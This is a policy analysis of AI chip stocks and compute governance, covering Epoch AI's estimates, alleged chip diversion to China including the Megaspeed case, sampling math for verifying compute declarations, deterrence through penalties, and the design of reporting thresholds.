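The figures for CoreWeave are better because it had to make disclosures to investors when it sold shares to the public. In a March 2025 filing with the SEC, it reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. Disclosures required by securities law can therefore reveal a company's compute when chips are most of what it owns. But during 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity each quarter, so Epoch AI had to work out the number of chips from that.

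### A 5% error is a million chips

The balance subtracts one large estimate from another, so a small error in either has a big effect on the result. If the production total is wrong by 5%, the error is:

20.2 million × 5% ≈ 1 million H100-equivalents

A change of one million H100-equivalents would move the estimate of unaccounted compute from 4.5 million to either 3.5 million or 5.5 million. One million is about twice the compute at the OpenAI and Oracle data centre in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the world, which had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. It is also enough for more than 1,300 holdings at the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule.

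An error of this size has already happened. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction on 15 April 2026, after the organisation found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. Larger errors are possible. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales of particular chips run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, although some of these errors should cancel out in the total.

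Delays also make compute seem to be missing, because chips can take weeks or months to get from the factory to a working data centre. Assuming a delay of three months, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, although customers had bought about 20 million. The difference of 4 million is nearly as large as the whole unaccounted total. If a regulator had compared chip sales with installed chips on 31 December 2025, about a fifth of the world's compute would have seemed to be missing, even if every owner had declared honestly.

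A regulator that started from factory output instead of sales would also have to account for unsold stock. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's totals leave it out.

### Compute in known buildings

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell a regulator where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15% of the 20.2 million. That figure is now out of date:

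| Date | Estimated share of the world's AI compute in facilities Epoch AI had identified |
|---|---|
| Cited by Koopmanschap and Barten | 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% |
| 16 September 2026 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% |

The figure for September, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, covers 86 sites. The rise comes from more research, not from any new duty to report. The latest figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of the world's AI compute may be at sites Epoch AI has not identified.

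Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres explains why the interval is so wide. Researchers find a site through news reports, building permits or satellite images, then count the cooling units outside it. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the cooling system can remove, and therefore how much power the computers use. Researchers then divide that power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, to get the number of chips.

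Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of computing equipment. Each H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of that, so the building could hold about 69,000 of them. If it contains B200s instead, at about 2,080 watts each, it could hold only about 48,000, but these would equal about 109,000 H100s because each B200 does more than twice as many operations per second. Epoch AI often has to guess which chips are inside from what the owner was buying at the time.

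The power estimates are fairly accurate. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For one Google building in Nebraska, researchers calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the fans, almost exactly the figure in the permit. But when they misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size.

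The database leaves out many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings can contain tens of thousands of chips but are hard to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Even for a site it knows well, Epoch AI may not know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

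| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware, so the developer that probably used the most compute would barely appear in a register of owners.

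### Estimates of chips diverted to China

Of the compute in this gap, holders have the strongest reason to hide chips that reach China in breach of US export controls. Three groups have published estimates, and all start from press reports and criminal cases.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), bases this estimate on a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate.

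An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as a starting point and projected it through 2025. Epoch AI then made its own estimate in April 2026. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
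| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI combined two calculations. One starts with the total diversion that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. The result was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

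The other calculation starts from sales inside China. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. The result was about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The first calculation depends heavily on the share of diversion that comes to light. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion took place. If investigators and journalists find 80% of all diversion, the true total is about 190,000. If they find 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, partly because researchers have estimated similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence of the rate for chips.

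Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, the US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. But the indictment explicitly states that $510 million of servers reached China, about a fifth of that amount. The other case is Megaspeed, discussed below.

The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, so their agreement provides less support than it seems to. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model to calculate sales inside China. All three would be wrong in the same direction if the press reports were unrepresentative.

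Epoch AI assumes that none of the sales Nvidia attributes to its largest customers included diverted chips. If so, the diverted chips probably came from the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "Other" group. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a fifth of that group, with a range of 9% to 48%. Even at the high end of that range, most of the compute with no publicly known owner has not gone to China illegally.

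The central estimate is only about 3% of the world's compute, but it would be over a third of what Chinese companies own. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without something like a requirement that providers identify their customers.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

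Megaspeed, a Singapore company with a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, split from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023. By November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

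The gap doesn't prove that anyone sent the chips to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre when Nvidia made its count. Epoch AI's estimate of diversion includes the possibility that none reached China. Settling the matter would require serial numbers for both the imported and the installed chips, or a record of where the uninstalled chips went.

A separate allegation concerns who used the chips that Megaspeed did install. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. An unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in South-East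 Asia, and that such prepayments are common in the industry. If Alibaba only rented the chips, they may never have left Malaysia, and whether the arrangement was lawful depends on the disputed history of US rules on remote access.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on its Entity List, which in effect bars them from buying controlled US technology. The listing reflects the department's view that the companies could help move advanced chips to buyers it has not approved. It is an administrative decision, not a court's finding that they have done so.

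In December 2026 the main claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Response | Official findings |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls | US authorities have been investigating since 2024; no reported charges |
| Megaspeed has ties to China | Nvidia denied this when the allegations first appeared in 2025 | None in court |
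| Apex belongs on the Entity List | Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips | Listed on 23 November |
| Speedmatrix may have channelled chips to Chinese users | Megaspeed makes the same general statement about compliance | Malaysian agencies are still checking |

No charges have been filed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Shilov reported Nvidia's early denial in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed broke local law, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's $4.2 Bn Deal Lands Its Singapore Unit On US Blacklist*.

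Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as saying on 12 November that he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own data centres. Later that month he said that verification was under way. If a company has no duty to declare its chips or its customers, the authorities can't open an investigation on the grounds that a report is missing or false. They have to suspect some other offence.

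### What data centres tell governments

Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would fill only part of this gap. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst told the paper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators only rent out space and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

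Since 2024, the EU has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. At 1,450 watts per chip, 500 kilowatts would run about 340 H100s, less than half the number in the US licence threshold of November 2026. The EU threshold therefore covers sites far smaller than those Epoch AI concentrates on. But operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have, so the figures for a bank's data centre and an AI developer's could be similar.

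Many of the data centres that should have filed in the first round did not. Regulators can't measure the shortfall exactly because they don't have a complete, independent count of the sites above 500 kilowatts. The filing rate is therefore an estimate, as was the UK's count of unregistered foreign property owners.

### What developers disclose about models

Outsiders can sometimes calculate how much compute a developer used to train a model. For the most common type of language model, a standard approximation is:

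training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, it said the model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published and is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone could check this figure without more information from Meta.

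OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the training compute nor the size of the model, citing competition and safety. Without the number of parameters, outsiders can't use the formula to calculate training compute, so they have to estimate it from less direct evidence, such as the model's performance or reports about the hardware. If a model is near a threshold, an error of a factor of two could place it on the wrong side.

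Developers also say little about their total computing capacity. Of the five in the table above, only OpenAI has published figures for several years, and it gives them in gigawatts of power: about 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents depends on an assumption about which chips used that power.

Choosing not to publish a model's training compute is not under-reporting either, since a developer may still give the figure to the European Commission, which does not have to publish it.

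### Official lists of AI systems

The US government has had trouble listing even its own AI systems. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about every use. The inventories of the other 15 had missing or inaccurate entries, and some included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

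GAO found a similar mistake in 2024 at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but one of them was not AI.

These lists don't include how many chips an agency has or how large its models are. The agencies had no obvious reason to hide most of the missing details, so the errors more likely came from unclear definitions and poor record-keeping. A company filing its first compute declaration could easily make similar errors.

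## Checking a compute declaration and penalising a false one

Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s at a data centre in Malaysia. A regulator has to confirm that those chips are there and find out whether the company has others it did not declare. Nuclear Engineering International describes the same two tasks for nuclear inspectors, who must verify the "correctness and completeness" of a country's statements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checks on declared uses of AI chips from the search for undeclared ones.

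Governments have so far done little to check compute declarations or penalise false ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the UK. All three relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Sampling declared chips

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a company declares N chips and D of them are missing, n random checks will find at least one missing chip with a probability of about:

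1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that 300 checks in a row do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The table shows how many checks they need for a 95% chance when different numbers are missing:

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks needed |
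|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 10 | About 26,000 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing. About 300 checks would be enough to detect that 1% of a declared million chips were missing, but that 1% is 10,000 chips. A regulator who wants to detect the loss of 1,000 H100s, more than the US licence threshold of about 760, therefore needs larger samples from larger holders.

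The formula is an approximation because it allows for checking the same chip twice. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) give the exact formula for inspectors who never repeat a check in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. The two formulas differ noticeably only when inspectors check a large share of the chips. In the last row of the table, the approximation would give 30,000 checks. The IAEA also uses an approximation to choose its sample sizes, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

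The 95% figure also depends on some assumptions:

- The inspectors choose the chips at random, and the company doesn't know in advance which ones they will choose.
- Each chip has a serial number that nobody can copy or move to another chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that makers often burn the number into the chip, so inspectors can read it both physically and digitally.
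- The inspectors recognise every missing chip they come to. The IAEA does not assume this about nuclear material, and allows for measurements that fail to reveal a shortfall. If chip inspectors recognised only 90% of the gaps, 300 checks would give a 93% chance of detection.

A missing chip isn't proof of a false declaration. If 500 of the 100,000 chips were away for repair, inspectors checking 300 chips would have a 78% chance of picking at least one of the absent ones. They would then need repair and shipping records to tell an honest absence from a suspicious one.

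When a company has several sites, inspectors should also calculate the chance of detection for all of them together. Bevill and colleagues found that the worst-case chance of detection can be lower, and is never higher, when material is missing from several groups of items rather than one. In their example of a uranium enrichment plant, which uses realistic but invented figures, the worst-case chance was only 11%.

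Shavit estimates that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring the chips to a central place. At that rate, one inspector could check samples of 300 chips from three large holders each year. He also estimates that it would take about 232 inspectors to catch any training run of about 10²⁵ operations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end and with 90% probability. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021, but it would also require chips that keep a record of their own work.

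That estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at 2.6-fold growth a year, the total would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock, so the same task would now need about 400 inspectors.

Remote checks could eventually replace some visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that would prove their rough location by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require better security than existing chips have, whereas inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

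### Searching for undeclared chips

Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling the declared ones. If a company declared 100,000 H100s and had another 20,000 somewhere else, inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

The table compares the main ways to find undeclared chips. It draws on Koopmanschap and Barten and on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

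| Method | Size at which it becomes unreliable | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' records | No stated size; weaker once chips are resold | Reasoning about how companies buy chips |
| Tracking chips from the factory | No stated size; misses chips sold before tracking began | Very few companies make the key parts |
| Electricity data | Ambiguous at 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s); little use at 1 megawatt | Number of other businesses that use as much power |
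| Satellite images | Below about 10 megawatts | One test of an image-recognition program |
| Inspections | No stated size, but inspectors must know where to look | Large data centres are obvious from the inside |
| Whistleblowers | No stated size; fewer people know about a small site | Experience in other fields |

The limit for satellite images is uncertain. It comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, but the largest of those four was only 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

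Small sites are also likely to be hard to identify in satellite images because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but by judgement rather than testing. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. All these estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

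Sellers' records can show who bought chips, whatever the building that houses them looks like. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities collect several years of records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, and compare the buyers with the companies that have filed declarations. A buyer who hasn't filed is not necessarily hiding anything, but the authorities would know whom to ask. The researchers expect this to help even with secret government projects, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage.

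Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a search for very large buildings could miss it. Under Shavit's version of this plan, monitors would record each chip at the factory and track it to its final owner. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last company to hold it would be responsible.

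Factory tracking would not cover chips already sold. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those older chips would fall to about 38% of the total after one year of tracking and 15% after two. But their number would stay about the same, so governments would need another way to find them.

### Malaysia's dispute over power data

Malaysia's planned disclosure law would cover data centres' electricity use as well as their chip imports. Companies planning new data centres would also have to say who will operate them and where, according to Reuters. One aim is to detect chips that enter Malaysia and are then sent on to countries such as China.

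Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* sees merit in the idea but objects that chips' real power use varies from their official ratings and that the plan lacks physical audits. Suppose a data centre declares 5,000 H100s. At the 1,450 watts per chip that Epoch AI allows, they would use 7.25 megawatts at full power. If the computers are using only 5 megawatts, there are several possible explanations:

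- About 1,550 of the chips are missing.
- All 5,000 are there, but they are working at less than full power.
- Some of the chips have arrived but nobody has installed them yet.

The regulator can't use the electricity bill to determine which of these is true or what type of chip is in use, and newer chips such as the B200 provide more computing power per watt.

Low power use is also common in Malaysia. In November 2025 the government reported that data centres there were using less than half of the electricity demand they had declared (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*). Officials suspected that some companies had applied for more power than they had customers for. If regulators treated every such shortfall as a sign of missing chips, they would suspect much of the industry. Malaysia plans to charge data centres for power capacity they reserve but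 don't use, which may make their declared demand more realistic.

Electricity data is better at exposing large contradictions, such as a site that uses many times the power its declared chips need. But Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training, and advises regulators not to base decisions on such monitoring until someone has measured its error rate.

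Customs records would help more to show whether chips have left the country. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking them for re-exports, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The ministry also said its visits to data centres used by Speedmatrix did not mean it had cleared anyone. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would need shipping manifests before he could act on a claim of illegal re-export, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

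If a company had imported 5,000 chips and exported none, inspectors could ask to see a random sample of the 5,000 by serial number. This would resolve most of the uncertainty that remains after checking the electricity bill. The ministry drafting the data-centre bill expects to present it to Parliament in 2027, so the details could still change.

### Chip registers in draft international agreements

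A government that wanted to sample another country's chips would need a list of them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations. Ansari says the eighth also proposes chip registries.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is among the most detailed. It covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register and would update it at least every 90 days. It would list the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available.

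The draft treaty also has rules to keep the register accurate. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Otherwise, a country could explain any missing chip by saying that it had failed and been thrown away.

Two other proposals also set low thresholds, requiring a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second respectively (about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16 bits). All of these thresholds are far below the roughly 10,000 H100s that satellites can reliably find, so the registers would depend heavily on sales records, inspections and informants.

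Scher and colleagues accept that a threshold of 16 H100s would be hard to enforce. They suggest that countries could start with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and work down, though this would give the owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### When hiding chips pays

A company that cares only about money has a reason to hide chips if:

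benefit of hiding > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the 1,000 missing H100s in the first example are worth $25,000 each, or $25 million in total, and the company sold them abroad in breach of US export rules. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, which is $50 million. For comparison, the largest fine in the SEC's September 2024 cases over late shareholding reports was $750,000. The table shows the expected penalty, meaning the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty:

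| Random checks of the 100,000 chips | Chance of detection | Expected export penalty | Expected securities fine at the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $2.5 million | $37,000 |
| 30 | 26% | $13 million | $195,000 |
| 300 | 95% | $48 million | $713,000 |

If the company made an extra $10 million by selling to a forbidden buyer, the break-even chance of detection would be $10 million divided by $50 million, or 20%. Reaching that chance takes 23 checks, so five checks would not deter the company but 30 would. When the penalty is large, a regulator can therefore deter this kind of cheating with fairly few inspections.

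More checks don't deter false declarations if the benefit is greater than the penalty. Elon Musk allegedly saved at least $150 million by disclosing his Twitter stake late, which is at least 200 times the $750,000 fine. Someone who expected a fine of that size would gain from filing late even if they were certain to be caught. Courts can also order people to give up their gains, which would narrow the gap. A penalty that grows with the size of the transaction, like the one for export violations, avoids much of this problem.

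These calculations probably overstate deterrence in some ways. Regulators may settle for less than the maximum penalty, and they have to prove a violation as well as detect it. But the formula leaves out prison, which may worry a manager more than a fine that the company pays. Deterrence in practice depends on the chance of detection that managers believe they face, so secret inspections will deter less than ones companies know about.

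The regulator can't calculate the chance of detecting chips that nobody declared. Under Epoch AI's assumption that about 25% of chip diversion is detected, the expected penalty in the example would be $12.5 million. If the true figure were 5%, the expected penalty would be $2.5 million.

### Whistleblower rewards and loss of access to chips

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection where inspectors have no list to check. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

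If ten employees know about the missing chips and each has a 5% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. Adding this to 30 random checks raises the chance of detection from 26% to 56%, and the expected export penalty from $13 million to $28 million. The calculation assumes that each employee decides independently. If the ten are a close-knit group, the chance of a report may be much lower.

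A reward could make employees more likely to report a false declaration. Under US securities law, whistleblowers can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. If a similar rule applied to the $50 million export penalty, an employee could receive between $5 million and $15 million. A $750,000 fine would bring no reward, so small penalties can weaken a reward programme.

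Governments can also cut off a company's supply of chips, as the United States did in November 2026 when it put Megaspeed and Speedmatrix on the Entity List. This can hurt a foreign company even if US authorities cannot collect a fine from it. If the company in the example expected to earn $40 million from future chip purchases, losing access would raise its total penalty from $50 million to $90 million. With 30 random checks, the expected penalty would be about $23 million.

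Chip makers have similar leverage. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49% of their services. Nvidia could refuse further sales to a partner that gave it false information.

The threat of losing access works best on companies that plan to keep buying chips. It has little effect on a company that already has all the chips it needs, and a company that has lost access has less to lose by hiding the chips it still has. A mistaken listing could also seriously harm an honest company, because a listing takes effect without a court finding.

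## Designing a reporting threshold for compute and models

No government appears to require everyone with a large stock of AI chips to report it. A government that wanted to would have to decide which unit to use, what level triggers a report, whose holdings count, who must file, by when, and who receives the reports. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what a threshold should achieve before they design it. Suppose a government wants a list of everyone who could train or run the most capable models, but does not want to limit what they hold.

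### The unit

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Anyone can count them, and inspectors can check serial numbers | 10,000 B200s have more than twice the TPP of 10,000 H100s |
| TPP | Exporters already calculate it | Ignores memory and the links between chips |
| FLOP/s | Easy to convert into training time | The answer depends on the bit length, unless the rule fixes one |
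| Power | Electricity companies already meter it | Newer chips do more work per watt, and other computers use power too |
| Training FLOP | Describes a particular model | Zero for a company that only rents out its chips |

Power is the least precise of these measures. According to Ansari, a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. A power threshold low enough to catch that run would also catch many ordinary server rooms.

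TPP is probably the best unit for the threshold. Each declaration should still list the number and type of chips, so that the regulator can convert it later if memory or another feature becomes a better measure of what chips can do.

### The level

The threshold could be a fixed amount of compute or a share of the world's stock. Companies had bought 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a threshold of 0.1% would have been 20,200 H100-equivalents, or about 320 million TPP. At $25,000 each, that many H100s would cost about $505 million. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in just under five months.

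If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a fixed threshold would soon diverge from one set as a percentage of the stock. Algorithms also improve, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that the gains were equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. The last column of the table uses that rate, which may have changed since.

| End of year | 0.1% of the world's stock | Share that 20,200 represents | H100-equivalents that could do what 20,200 could in 2025 |
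|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20,200 | 0.1% | 20,200 |
| 2026 | 52,500 | 0.04% | 8,000 |
| 2027 | 137,000 | 0.015% | 3,200 |

A 0.1% threshold would keep the list short, since no more than 999 unrelated holders can each have more than 0.1% of the total. But a company with 30,000 H100s would drop off the list within a year even if it kept all its chips, although by then it could train a more capable model with them. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower training thresholds. They see grounds for raising them if there is evidence that the models covered pose little risk, or if a growing number of filers have modest resources.

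Fixed thresholds on training compute also cover more models over time. Two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* was published. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Ansari notes that one group of researchers has recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

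A fixed amount that officials must review each year seems the better choice for chips, because holders could apply it without knowing the world total. The law should expressly let officials raise or lower the threshold, unlike the 1975 law behind Form 13F, which mentions only lowering it.

### The cost of each report

A lower threshold reveals more chips but increases the number of filers. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* sets out the usual economic case for exempting small firms, which is that the fixed costs of complying burden them most, while the benefit of regulating a firm generally grows with its size.

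Here is an invented country with 1 million H100s, where each report costs the filer and the regulator $100,000 a year between them:

| Threshold | Filers | H100s reported | Total cost | Cost per extra H100 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 800,000 | $0.4 million | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 920,000 | $1.4 million | $8 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 980,000 | $5.4 million | $67 |
| None | 254 | 1,000,000 | $25.4 million | $1,000 |

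The country could reasonably stop at 10,000 or 1,000, depending on what it fears from a holder with a few thousand chips.

The table assumes that holders do not react to the threshold. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, modelled firms that do. In his model, every firm's output causes some harm. Regulation reduces the harm per unit but costs the firm money, and firms at or below a threshold output are exempt. The most productive firms stay above the threshold and comply. A middle group keeps its output exactly at the threshold, and the least productive firms would have been below it anyway.

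If the government raises the threshold, some firms that were just above it cut their output to become exempt. For each of them:

change in harm = (exempt output × harm per unit without regulation) − (former output × harm per unit with regulation)

Suppose a regulated firm makes 120 units that each cause $2 of harm, or $240 in total. It then cuts output to 100 units to become exempt. If harm per unit rises to $3 as a result, total harm rises to $300, but if it rises only to $2.20, total harm falls to $220 and the exemption has reduced harm.

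Kaplow finds that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a larger exemption. When the threshold rises, the firms that cut output to qualify for the exemption are those that were earning the same profit either way. If such a firm saves $200,000 in compliance costs, it also loses $200,000 by producing less. Compliance costs still affect which firms cut output, but Kaplow shows that higher costs can either raise or lower the best threshold.

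Kaplow's model deals with harmful production, not reports, so only part of it applies to compute. If a company cut its holding from 12,000 H100s to 10,000 to avoid reporting, it would probably sell the other 2,000. The country would have as many chips as before, but the register might show 12,000 fewer. Shrinking to avoid reporting therefore has little of the benefit that shrinking to avoid a rule can have in the model. Few companies would do it just to save $100,000, which is only 0.03% of what 12,000 H100s cost. They would have a stronger motive if reporting led to publicity or restrictions.

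Kaplow also warns that exemptions can draw harmful activity towards small firms. Someone who wanted to hide a training run could rent from several data centres that were each too small to have to file.

### Whose holding counts

Each chip normally has one owner, so counting by owner gives the most accurate total. Operators know where the chips are and can show them to an inspector. Tenants decide what the chips do, and some of the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of their chips. Counting all chips owned under one ultimate parent stops a company from avoiding the rule by splitting them among subsidiaries.

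Suppose a parent company has ten subsidiaries that each own 3,000 H100s. The parent also rents 15,000 from an unrelated cloud company, which owns 60,000. The reporting threshold is 20,200.

| Attribution rule | Who files | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Each company counts the chips it owns | Cloud company: 60,000 | Nothing about the parent or its subsidiaries |
| Each ultimate parent counts the chips its group owns | Cloud company: 60,000. Parent: 30,000 | The correct total of 90,000, but no sign that the parent can use 45,000 |
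| Each ultimate parent counts the chips its group owns or rents | Cloud company: 60,000. Parent: 45,000 | The parent's full capacity, but a total of 105,000 when only 90,000 chips exist |

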